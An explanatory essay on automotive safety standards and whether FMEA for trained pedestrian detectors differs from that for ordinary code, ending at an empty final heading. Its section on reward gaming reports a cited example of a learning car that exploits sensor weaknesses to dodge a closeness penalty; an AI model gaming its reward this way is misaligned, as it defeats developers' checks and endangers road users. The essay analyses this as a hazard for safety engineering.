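# Does failure analysis for machine-learning components differ from failure analysis for conventional software?

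## What failure analysis is, and what a machine-learning component is

Failure analysis is the branch of safety engineering that studies how the parts of a system can fail and what harm could follow. Engineers do much of it during design, when changes are easier to make. They first developed the methods for mechanical and electrical parts and later extended them to software. Cars now also contain machine-learning components, which developers train on data instead of writing line by line. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked whether the failure analysis of such a component has to differ from that of an ordinary program.

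ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it look for hazards (states of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm) that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems could cause. They grade each hazard and develop the hardware and software as rigorously as the grade requires. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, notes that vehicle approval does not depend on following the standard. The draft of the next edition, which ISO sent to ballot in October 2026, does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing in it malfunctions.

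A car with an automatic emergency brake contains both machine-learning and conventional software. A camera films the road ahead, and a pedestrian detector, a trained model, marks the people in each picture. A short conventional program calculates the car's speed. The brake controller combines their outputs and brakes if the car is about to hit someone.

### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when what a component delivers departs from what it should deliver. Before that, part of the component's state has usually become incorrect in a way that may lead to a failure. The paper calls this an "error", though "internal error" is clearer. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the internal error, so somebody has to decide what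 the cause was.

Suppose the speed program receives metres per second from the wheel sensors, but the brake controller takes kilometres per hour, so the program must multiply by 3.6. A programmer forgot the multiplication in the branch of the code that runs after a sensor restarts. The missing factor is the fault, and it is dormant until a sensor restarts. If that happens at 20 metres per second, a variable that should hold 72 holds 20, which is the internal error. The program fails when it passes 20 to the brake controller. If the car had been standing still, the same branch would have run but caused no error, because zero times 3.6 is zero.

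One component's failure is the next component's fault. The brake controller works correctly, but it calculates with the wrong speed. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop from 72 km/h, but the controller, using 20 km/h, calculates just under 2 metres. It will brake far too late, and the hazard is that the car closes on a pedestrian without braking.

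The chain can also stop before a failure occurs. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many internal errors never affect the program's external behavior, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

Three things that people easily confuse need separate names. The failure mode is the manner of failing as seen from outside the component: the delivered speed is too low. The cause is the missing factor, and the effect is late braking. Much depends on where the analyst stands, since "brakes too late" is an effect of the speed program's failure and at the same time a failure mode of the brake controller. One mode can also have several causes. A wrong tyre size in the settings would produce a speed that is too low as well. (The 2004 paper goes on to sort failure modes by, among other things, whether the content is wrong, the timing is wrong or the service halts.)

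People sometimes disagree about what a component should deliver. A component can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification described the wrong thing, which is why Avižienis and colleagues call failures potentially "subjective and disputable". For example, people may disagree about whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, but not about the correct result of a unit conversion.

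### Filling in one row of an FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, turns this chain into a table. NASA's software engineering handbook describes it as a "bottom-up" technique, in which the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and traces each one upward to see whether it can end in a hazard. The car industry has used FMEA since the late 1960s, according to SAE International, the engineers' standards body. Since 2019 the industry has had a common handbook from the American trade group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA. It lists seven steps (AIAG, 2019): planning and preparation, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and results documentation.

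For the emergency brake, the team would first agree on the scope and schedule. It would then break the system into elements and note how they connect. The speed program, for example, connects the wheel sensors to the brake controller. Next, the team would write down what each element is for. In the failure analysis, it would list the ways each element could fail to do its job. If the program's job is to deliver the speed in km/h, it could deliver no value, a late value or a wrong one. The team would trace each of these failures down to its causes and up to its effects.

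The next step is to assign three ratings, each from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how likely the cause is. Detection is higher when the existing checks are more likely to miss the problem, and a 10 means they almost certainly would. The risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, so it can range from 1 to 1,000. A finished row might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

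| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Convert wheel speed from m/s to km/h and pass it to the brake controller |
| Failure mode | Delivered speed is too low |
| Cause | Multiplication by 3.6 missing in the branch that runs after a sensor restart |
| Effect | Controller underestimates the braking distance; car brakes too late and may hit a pedestrian |
| Existing check | Unit test at five speeds, none of them after a restart |
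| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 3 × 7 = 210 |

The cause in the table is a guess about what a programmer could get wrong. The team does not know that the multiplication is missing; if it did, somebody would fix the line instead of rating it. The guess is useful because it reveals that the test never covers a restart. In the optimisation step, the team adds a test that does, adds a comparison against the speed from satellite positioning, names a person and a deadline, and rates the row again. Severity stays at 10 because a late brake is as dangerous as before. If the detection rating falls from 7 to 2, the product of the ratings falls to 60.

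Multiplying ranks is a crude way to set priorities, as Quality Digest (2020) shows with two failure modes. One is rated 10, 8 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection, and the other is rated 3, 8 and 10, so both products are 240. Yet the first can kill, while the second can at worst cause a customer minor annoyance. Engineers knew about this problem, and the older rules required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product. The 2019 handbook replaces the risk priority number with an action-priority table, which assigns one of three priorities to each combination of ratings, based first on severity, then on occurrence, then on detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a proposal by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, still uses the risk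 priority number.

### Why software fits the table badly

NASA bases its software version of FMEA on MIL-STD-1629, a widely used hardware procedure, and substitutes software components for hardware components. This substitution matters more than it may seem to, because code does not age as hardware does. A workshop that has replaced thousands of brake hoses knows that they crack, leak or swell shut as they age, whereas NASA describes code as "either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)".

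So a software failure is always systematic, meaning that it follows from a fault in specification, design or coding. The factor was already missing when the car left the factory. Given the same inputs and internal state, the program will deliver the same wrong speed every time. But *Software dependability and safety* (2017), a handbook from the European space standards body ECSS, says that the conditions under which such faults cause failures are extremely difficult to predict, and that the failures often look random to observers.

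Occurrence is the hardest column to rate for software. For a sensor, the team can look up how many units failed per million hours. No comparable figure exists for a line of code, and VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) states that software has no reliable failure probabilities. Researchers have proposed mathematical models to supply them. ECSS advises against using these models to show that a system meets its reliability targets, because their assumptions do not hold for the vast majority of custom-built software, and it leaves probability out when it grades how critical a piece of software is. An occurrence rating of 3 for the missing factor is therefore an opinion about how likely programmers are to make that mistake.

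Failure modes are also harder to list. Haapanen and Helminen (2002), in *Failure mode and effects analysis of software-based automation systems*, a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, observed that analysts usually know the failure modes of hardware in advance but generally do not know those of software. They quote a saying that "software modules do not fail, they only display incorrect behaviour". *Composable Framework Support for Software-FMEA* points out that a small change in a program's logic can greatly alter how it responds to faults, so knowledge about one component carries over poorly to another. An analyst without a description of the component's behaviour may have to assume that any wrong output is possible.

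Engineers use FMEA on software anyway. VDA complains that risk analysis of software still typically relies on methods designed for hardware. It keeps FMEA as one of fifteen methods in its own guidance, but warns that FMEA cannot reveal risks from states that nobody specified or modelled. The guidance explicitly includes AI models in the software it covers.

### How a model comes to detect pedestrians

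Salay and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of component by where their behaviour comes from, which is a trained model for a machine-learning (ML) component and a program for a conventional one. A program's code may be written by a person or generated by a tool.

The pedestrian detector takes one camera picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model rates its contents as a pedestrian. The brake controller acts on boxes above some threshold, say 0.5. Between picture and boxes sits a neural network, a long sequence of simple calculations arranged in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

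h = σ(Wx + b)

where W and b hold the layer's weights, which are adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed activation function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result h is the input to the next layer. The developers choose the topology: how many layers there are, how large they are, which activation functions they use and how they connect. They do not choose the weights, of which a modern detector has millions. Those usually start out as random numbers, and at that point the boxes are nonsense.

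Training needs examples. For the detector, the training set consists of street pictures in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian by hand. It also needs a learning algorithm, whose first ingredient is a loss, a formula that scores how far the model's output lies from the human label. With N pictures x₁ to x_N, their labels y₁ to y_N, and f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w, the average loss is

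L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

An optimiser then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average, w ← w − η∇L(w), and repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of pictures at a time. The step size η is one of the settings that the developers pick. When the loss stops improving they freeze the weights, test the model on pictures that it has not met in training, and install it in the car. (Some other models learn without labels, or from a reward for good behaviour instead of a loss.)

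Schmitt and colleagues divide the development of an ML component into eleven steps, from the first request for data to the analysis of feedback on the finished model. Five of these steps come before training and concern only the data.

The finished weights contain no line that defines a pedestrian the way "multiply by 3.6" defines the speed conversion. Salay and colleagues note that training can end with many different sets of weights, so a second run on the same pictures may produce a model that has different weights but behaves much like the first.

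### Why a trained model always has an error rate

When the detector misses a pedestrian or marks a lamp post as one, it has made a misprediction: its output differs from the right answer for that picture. The share of mispredictions is the model's error rate. (The "error" in this established phrase has nothing to do with an internal error.)

Developers cannot expect to train the rate down to zero, because the examples can never cover the whole task. The number of possible colour pictures of 1920 by 1080 pixels has more than fourteen million digits. Almost none of these pictures show a street, but those that do are still far too many to collect. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, says that data specify what an ML component should do and that this specification will always be incomplete.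 Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that a picture lying between two training pictures should get an answer lying between their labels. A perfect score on the training set would prove little, because a model can reach it by learning incidental details of those pictures.

The National Academies list further reasons that apply directly to a camera in a car. At a distance, in fog or at night, the picture may not contain enough information to identify what is in it. Training favours common cases over rare ones, because common cases dominate the average loss. A model can rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, as when a system for telling bears from dogs used the snow in the background. The people who draw the boxes also make mistakes. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with ML "will never be perfect" and that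 the design of the whole system has to allow for this.

If the detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, developers can estimate its miss rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. This estimate is valid only if the test pictures are a fair sample of what the car will meet. Even then, as Salay and colleagues point out, the rate over any finite stretch of driving can differ from the long-run rate. The rate for a particular group can also be much higher than the average. If 50 of the 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector misses 20 of them, the miss rate for that group is 40%, while the overall rate is still 2%.

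For the speed program, one corrected line removes the failure at every speed. When a model misses a wheelchair user, the cause may also be a fault that an engineer can identify, such as a batch of pictures with missing boxes. The cause may instead be a limit in what the model can do, even though nothing is broken. Safety engineers call such a limit a functional insufficiency.

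## The argument that failure analysis stays the same

When the detector misses a wheelchair user, the fault may lie in the labels, in the network or in the software that runs the network. Salay and colleagues accept that engineers may need different tools to find these faults, but argue that the analysis of failures can stay as it is. The argument takes up two short paragraphs of their paper. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

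1. Some of the faults that engineers list for neural networks are really faults in the conventional software that runs the network.
2. Others are specific to machine learning. They lie in the topology, the learning algorithm or the training set.
3. All that a fault can do is raise the error rate of the finished component.
4. A higher error rate means one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input.
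5. Most failures of conventional software are also incorrect outputs for a given input.
6. Therefore the failure analysis of an ML component is no different from that of a program, and the existing recommendations of ISO 26262 apply.

Their example of a fault that only seems specific to machine learning is a neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) whose connection changes at random while the network is in use. Training has finished by then, and the connections are just numbers in the car's memory, so if one changes, something outside the model has gone wrong. For instance, another program may have written to the wrong address, and it could just as well have overwritten a variable in the speed calculation. But the speed program has no equivalent of a batch of street pictures with no boxes around wheelchair users, because it wasn't trained on data.

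### Earlier catalogues of neural-network faults

Engineers had been thinking about the faults of neural networks for well over a decade by 2017. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that networks in safety-related work had only advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that one was safe. They proposed four criteria for such an argument:

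- The network correctly performs the function it is meant to perform, or at least part of it.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not create hazardous outputs.

They defined a fault in the inputs as an input outside the set that the developers had specified, such as a picture of a snowstorm if nobody had planned for snow. They thought that a monitor on the outputs might help with the last criterion. For the first criterion, they wanted analysts to look inside the network and relate its weights and neurons to what it does, because they did not think it was enough to study which outputs follow from which inputs. They also expected that existing ways of identifying hazards might need adapting.

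Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, listed the faults and failure modes that each of their criteria covers. The faults include a weight with the wrong value, a topology that cannot learn the desired function, an activation function that responds when it should not, a misplaced connection and an unsuitable learning algorithm. To make the network's internal workings readable, they favoured a "hybrid" network. Developers start with written rules, train the network, and then extract rules from it for hazard analysis.

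In 2006 engineers still had no risk assessment guidance written for neural networks, and the general frameworks for software did not always fit. Salay and colleagues cite the 2007 paper as a catalogue of fault types and failure modes. They also cite a 2007 book by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah that gives guidance on verifying neural networks.

The 2007 catalogue fits poorly with the claim that there is only one failure mode. Besides an undesired output for a valid input, it lists an output that fluctuates over a series of inputs, a missing output, a late response and a memory overflow. Much of this difference arises because Kurd and colleagues had in mind networks that could keep learning in service and even add neurons, and so could run out of memory or slow down. The pedestrian detector has frozen weights and does about the same number of calculations for every picture. If its output is late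 or missing, the cause is probably in the underlying software or hardware, which Salay and colleagues treat as conventional. Their claim is therefore most plausible for ML-specific faults in a model that has stopped learning.

### Whether a fault can only raise the error rate

Taken literally, the third step is too strong. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a longer follow-up by two of the three authors, list an inadequate representation of safety in the loss among the faults of the training procedure. Such a fault need not raise the error rate. Suppose one version of the detector makes 100 misses and 300 false alarms on a test set. Another version, whose developers forgot that a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm, makes 300 misses and 100 false alarms on the same pictures. Both make 400 mispredictions, but the second misses three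 times as many pedestrians.

The argument holds with a small correction. An ML-specific fault changes which outputs are wrong, and may also change how many, but the only kind of failure it causes is still a wrong output.

One can also dispute whether each misprediction is a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the definitions of an international vocabulary standard, in which a component fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. If the developers specified a miss rate of at most 2%, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred is still within its limits. Salay and colleagues use a stricter sense, counting individual mispredictions as failures, when they say that developers must assume an ML component "will periodically fail". The stricter sense suits the emergency brake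 better, since a single miss can kill someone.

The paper gives no figures to support the fifth step's claim that *most* software failures are incorrect outputs. But to show that ML components bring no new failure mode, it is enough that conventional programs can also deliver incorrect outputs, as the speed program in the last example did.

### Why the argument is persuasive

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers view a component from the outside, so they don't see its training set or weights. For example, a brake controller that relies on an object detector receives only the detector's list of bounding boxes.

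Suppose that the car is travelling at 72 km/h, and that no box for the pedestrian reaches the threshold of 0.5 until the pedestrian is 15 metres away. The people who labelled the training pictures may have left out distant pedestrians. The developers may have chosen a topology that shrinks each picture so much that distant people vanish. Or a programmer may have made a mistake in the conventional code that removes duplicate boxes. The controller receives the same list in all three cases. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car's speed when it reaches the pedestrian is

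√(20² − 2 × 8 × 15) = √160 ≈ 12.6 metres per second,

or about 46 km/h. The effect is the same and so is its severity. A protection that works on the car as a whole, such as a radar that also triggers the brake, helps equally against all three causes.

A detector without machine learning, built from hand-written rules about legs, heads and outlines, would also miss people, probably more of them. An FMEA of the emergency brake would contain the row "pedestrian present, no box delivered" for either detector, and the team could write much of that row before anyone had decided how to build the detector.

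Some of the difficulties people raise about ML components were raised earlier about conventional software. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that a joint American and European committee on AI in aviation was arguing over whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates at all. Opinion was divided in the same way as it had been over conventional software. If engineers kept using FMEA for conventional software without ever settling the question, the lack of a settled answer for models is a weak reason to treat them differently.

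### How reward gaming fits in

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the argument. In this method, a model learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. The model may learn to *game* its reward, collecting it without doing what the developers wanted. Salay and colleagues describe a self-driving car that loses reward for driving too close to other cars. It learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that they do not register how close it is, and it avoids the penalty while still driving too close.

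No ordinary program behaves like this, and the authors introduce the example as a hazard due to "the unique ways an ML component can fail". They still fit it into the existing scheme by tracing it to a fault in the reward function: the developers wanted to penalise closeness, but their formula penalises *measured* closeness. The failure is that the trained component gives driving commands that bring the car too close to others, and the hazard is a car with too little room to stop. Since ISO 26262 already deals with hazards that arise from faults, the authors conclude that it can deal with this one.

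The commands count as incorrect output only if someone judges them by a standard other than the reward. The component scored very well on the reward formula, but its outputs are incorrect because the developers failed to write down something they wanted. Conventional software has the same problem whenever a program meets a mistaken specification, so the example does not refute the claim of a single failure mode. It does show that the label "incorrect output" gives an analyst little information. A team that wrote only that label in the failure-mode column would have no particular reason to check whether a car can earn more reward by blinding its own sensors.

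### What the authors wanted to change

The 2017 paper identifies five areas in which ISO 26262 should treat ML components differently from other software, including "faults and failure modes". It recommends that the standard require tools for finding faults that take the special features of ML into account. The paper sees this as an opportunity, since a tool that looks for faults in a training set or a topology could work for many kinds of task, including pedestrian detection. It therefore supports changing the search for faults but keeping the analysis of failures the same.

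They also went through the 75 techniques that the standard lists for developing software. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. For each of the 34, they asked whether developers could use it on an ML component.

| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it is | Fault injection, in which testers damage a component on purpose | Testers can break a network's links or change its weights at random |
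| Usable after adaptation | Walk-through, in which people read through the implementation together | People cannot read a network's weights as they read code |
| Not applicable | Avoiding multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to it |

Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques (about 40%) fell into the last group. Salay and colleagues blamed a bias in the standard towards languages such as C and Java, which also causes problems for some other styles of programming. They suggested that the standard state what each technique is for. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clearer, so the standard could require accepted ways of increasing clarity and leave the details open.

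Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) interviewed two functional safety experts about this list for *Automotive safety and machine learning*. The study focused on the strictest of the standard's four grades, for which the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques. Seven of the 27 needed adaptation. The experts thought that current tools already covered three of these, and for most of the others they wanted to move the requirements from the finished network to its design, training and testing. Two interviews are limited evidence, but this advice agrees with the 2017 paper that engineers should look for problems in how the model was developed.

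Salay and Czarnecki later calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain usable under less favourable conditions, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. With a full specification but a model that people cannot interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods, which include reviews and code analysis. With an interpretable model but no specification, about half of each remain. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, and they give no figure for that combination.

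The paper also recommends that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera pictures directly into steering commands. Such a car has no separate pedestrian detector that passes a list of boxes to the next component. Analyzing a component's failures from the outside requires a separate component with its own inputs and outputs, so the paper's conclusion depends on developers using ML inside an architecture that people have designed.

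### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if the argument is right about failure modes, that doesn't establish its conclusion about the whole failure analysis, because an FMEA records much more than the failure mode. The illustrative entries below show how two faults might appear under the same failure mode.

| Column | Fault in conventional code | Fault in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | No box delivered for a pedestrian | No box delivered for a pedestrian |
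| Effect | Car brakes too late or not at all | Car brakes too late or not at all |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Cause | A loop drops the last box in the list | Labels are missing for many wheelchair users |
| Basis for occurrence | Opinion about how often programmers make this mistake | Recheck of a sample of labels |
| Useful check | Unit test with a known list of boxes | Separate miss rate for wheelchair users |
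| Remedy | Correct the loop | Draw the missing boxes, retrain and test again |

Salay and colleagues could answer that the entries differ between any two parts. Engineers use the same kind of table to record a cracked brake hose and a factor that a programmer forgot. It is true that different causes alone do not prove the need for a different analysis. But the move from hardware to software shows the risk of keeping the same table. Engineers kept it, but lost the failure statistics that had made the occurrence column meaningful.

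The conclusion also needs a premise that the authors do not state: the methods engineers already use to find causes, estimate likelihood, judge checks and choose remedies for programs work equally well for trained models. Their request for ML-specific tools is evidence against this premise, at least for finding causes and judging checks. They could avoid the conflict by using "failure analysis" narrowly, to mean tracing a wrong output forward to its effects on the car. The conclusion would then follow easily, but it would cover only part of FMEA, which they describe as a way to identify how faults lead to failures that may cause harm.

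The likelihood of failure may even be easier to estimate for a trained model than for conventional software. Pai points out that EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts failure rates for ML models but denies that software has them, which Pai considers a contradiction. EASA's position has some merit, since developers can at least measure a detector's miss rate on a test set. Either way, EASA does not treat failure analysis as the same for both.

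The missing premise looks weakest for remedies, and the best evidence comes from Salay and Czarnecki's follow-up. They note that developers can eliminate every software error on inputs they already know about, so ISO 26262 treats each test failure as serious and requires someone to assess it. A detector that misses 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians would need 200 assessments, with no expectation that the number will ever reach zero. To repair a failure, they suggest asking whether more or different data would help, whether to change the features, the learning algorithm or the type of model, and whether an ordinary program could do the job instead. Most of these questions do not apply to the speed program.

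How far the premise fails depends on several disputed questions. Many faults in an ML system may be ordinary software or hardware faults, for which the old methods are enough. Ordinary debugging may or may not find the rest. "Incorrect output" may be too broad a category to be useful, and later work by the same researchers on patterns of misperception and on an FMEA for classifiers suggests that they came to want narrower categories. People also disagree about whether engineers can predict and repair mispredictions the way they do software failures.

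Two more fundamental objections concern cases that the chain from fault to failure to harm leaves out. A car can cause harm while every component delivers the right output. A model can also deliver a wrong output without an identifiable fault, partly because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) allows for the second case. It leaves faults in running the model to standards such as ISO 26262, much as Salay and colleagues do with the neuron that changes its connection. But for the model itself, the analysis starts from types of insufficiency, treats these as the failure modes, and looks for the causes of each.

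## The view that a model can be wrong without containing a fault

Suppose the developers investigate one missed pedestrian until they have nothing left to check. The person was 60 metres away at dusk, wearing a grey coat in front of a grey wall. The code does what the programmers intended, the labels are right, the training set contains many dusk scenes, and training ran normally. The model still gave the person a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so the car did not brake.

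In the 2017 argument, an ML component's failures come from faults in the code, the topology, the learning algorithm or the training set. Here there seems to be no such fault. If a model can be wrong when nothing is broken, an analyst who starts from a list of possible faults will overlook some of the ways the model can hurt people.

Even the best possible detector would miss some people in this way. Imagine 100 identical pictures of a grey smudge, where 30 of the smudges are people and 70 are patches of wall. The most accurate score possible from the picture alone is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses all 30 people, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches them but also reports 70 pedestrians who are not there. Different weights would not help. The developers could buy a better camera, but if the existing camera counts as a fault, then every design that accepts some risk contains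 faults.

### Functional insufficiencies and their triggers

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a companion to ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise in cars even when every part works as built. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These can be inadequate specifications for the whole car or one of its parts, or inadequate performance by a part.

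The emergency brake could have either kind of insufficiency. If its designers required the car to brake only for people who are standing or walking, the specification is insufficient because it omits people who have fallen in the road. The detector's performance is insufficient if the designers required braking at dusk but the detector is poor at distinguishing grey coats from grey walls.

An insufficiency does harm only in certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions, as Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain. For the missed pedestrian, the chain looks like this:

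1. The detector performs poorly when a person and the background have similar brightness (the functional insufficiency).
2. At dusk, someone in a grey coat steps into the road in front of a grey wall (the triggering condition).
3. The detector delivers no box above the threshold, and the car keeps its speed (the hazardous behaviour).

This looks a lot like the chain from fault to failure, since the missing factor of 3.6 in the speed program also had no effect until a sensor restarted. The difference is in the first link. In the speed program an engineer finds a line that contradicts the specification, whereas in the detector the engineer finds a limit on how well the model tells two things apart, which can be larger or smaller.

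In 2018, when ISO 21448 was still in preparation, Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that it dealt with such limits in the hazard analysis and in tests of the whole vehicle, but had no requirements for how to develop the software itself.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the causes

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which addresses AI components directly. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Its scope lists three sources of risk in an AI element. The examples below are illustrative.

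| Source of risk | Example in the pedestrian detector | Standard that supplies the method |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | Misses a person in a grey coat at dusk | ISO 21448, extended |
| Systematic error | Code in the car swaps the red and blue values of each pixel, unlike the code used in training | ISO 26262, tailored |
| Random hardware error | A memory cell flips and changes one weight | ISO 26262, tailored |

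The three parts of Clause 6.7 of the document, on "error concepts, fault models and causal models", cover the chain from cause to effect, the classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. Classifying errors by impact makes sense for a detector, since a bounding box that is slightly too wide matters less than a missing one. ISO also proposes a causal model of where insufficiencies come from, and developers use it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

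This division differs from the one in the 2017 argument, in which Salay and colleagues counted a batch of pictures with missing boxes as a fault in the training set. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are meant to look for "dataset insufficiencies" and their root causes, and the missing boxes would probably count as one. So some of the disagreement is about terminology. It becomes substantive in cases like the grey coat, where the developers have looked for something to correct and found nothing.

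The document still relies on the older approach. Skoglund and colleagues read it as leaving everything except the trained model and the AI system around it to ISO 26262. On this reading, a conventional program that resizes pictures before they enter the network falls under the old standard, even though it is part of the AI system. ISO also leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the existing standards, and notes that ISO 26262 alone is enough for some AI technology. The 2017 paper and ISO agree on the step from a wrong output to its effect on the car.

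### The standards in late 2026

Most of these documents are under revision. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered the first parts of a full international standard on the same subject. The scope of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* no longer lists three sources of risk and mentions only risk "due to AI errors". ISO may not have given up the distinction, because Part 1 will define the terms and work on it has only begun.

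The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Voting on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* began in October and will end in January 2027. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, which contains the requirements for safety analyses, was a working draft when its comment period closed in March. Both drafts exclude nominal performance, so a detector that misses people at its normal rate will still fall under the other standards. ISO lists a second edition of ISO 21448 as having reached the working-draft stage in July.

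Outside the car industry, the general document is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes risk factors and available methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its notice of the proposal that the existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. TS 22440 was still in draft in the spring of 2026, when comments closed on its Part 3, which contains examples.

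Chinese and American experts are leading the development of another international standard on AI safety in cars. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report on China.org.cn, it will include an analysis of failure modes across the whole life cycle. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving and wants to divide it among the AI subsystems. Engineers have long divided failure rates this way for hardware, and they can do so without deciding whether a fault caused each incident.

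### Why there is no complete rule for a pedestrian

The deeper reason for separating insufficiencies from faults concerns specifications. We can call an output a failure only if we know what the component should deliver. For the speed program, the rule y = 3.6x gives the right answer for every wheel speed, including untested ones.

It is hard to write a rule that defines a pedestrian. "A person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users. "Any person outside a vehicle" includes someone looking out of an upstairs window, and it is unclear whether it includes a child on a tricycle. Even a perfect definition in words would not enable a computer to identify which of the millions of possible pixel patterns fit it. Spanfelner and colleagues argued in 2012 that functions that depend on perceiving the surroundings may be impossible to specify completely. In support, Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that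 people cannot fully capture everyday categories in rules and also need examples. ISO 26262, however, assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete, so that engineers can check each stage of the design against the one before.

Developers use a training set because they lack the rule. With N labelled pictures, they ask for a function f such that

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, N

and infinitely many functions satisfy this. They agree on the N pictures and can disagree about any other picture. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that a training set cannot replace a specification, whose value for safety is that it covers cases nobody has listed. The world can also change after the examples were collected. If electric scooters become common a year after the developers took their pictures, the training set contains no mistake, yet it describes streets that no longer exist.

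When the detector misses the grey coat, nobody can point to a written requirement that the weights violate. The developers defined the task for the learning algorithm only through the training set, which did not include that picture.

### Judging a model by its use

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly that correctness is the wrong standard for a trained model. A sorting program that puts one list in a thousand in the wrong order has a bug, but developers expect a model to make some wrong predictions and accept them if the model is useful enough. Kästner compares a trained model to a scientific one. Newton's mechanics gives slightly wrong answers for fast-moving objects, but engineers don't consider this a defect when they design a bridge, because they only need answers that are close enough for bridges.

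On this view, the same detector can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. A miss rate of 2% is fine for counting visitors in a shopping street but may be far too high for an emergency brake, depending on what else in the car would catch the misses.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, shows how developers can put this into practice by applying the document to a component that finds stop signs. The example starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving, then uses the braking distance and the number of pictures per second to work out what the component must achieve. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres of one, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The example sets these requirements without defining what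 a stop sign looks like.

These requirements then become a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines misses, false detections and badly placed boxes. The model must reach the minimum in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with partly hidden or damaged signs. Developers train many candidate models, discard those that fall short, and choose the one with the best balance between misses and false detections, without ever asking which candidate is correct.

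A component can meet a requirement of this kind and still be unsafe. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and takes the same number of pictures of each. If the component misses 5% of the pictures of every sign, the car will still notice all 20. If it recognises 19 signs in every picture but never recognises the twentieth, which is behind a branch, it also scores 95%, but the car drives through a junction without stopping. The second pattern is a serious possibility because a triggering condition, such as a branch or a bank of fog, usually lasts for many pictures in a row. Hawkins partly addresses this problem by asking developers to report known insufficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

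### Replies to the no-fault view

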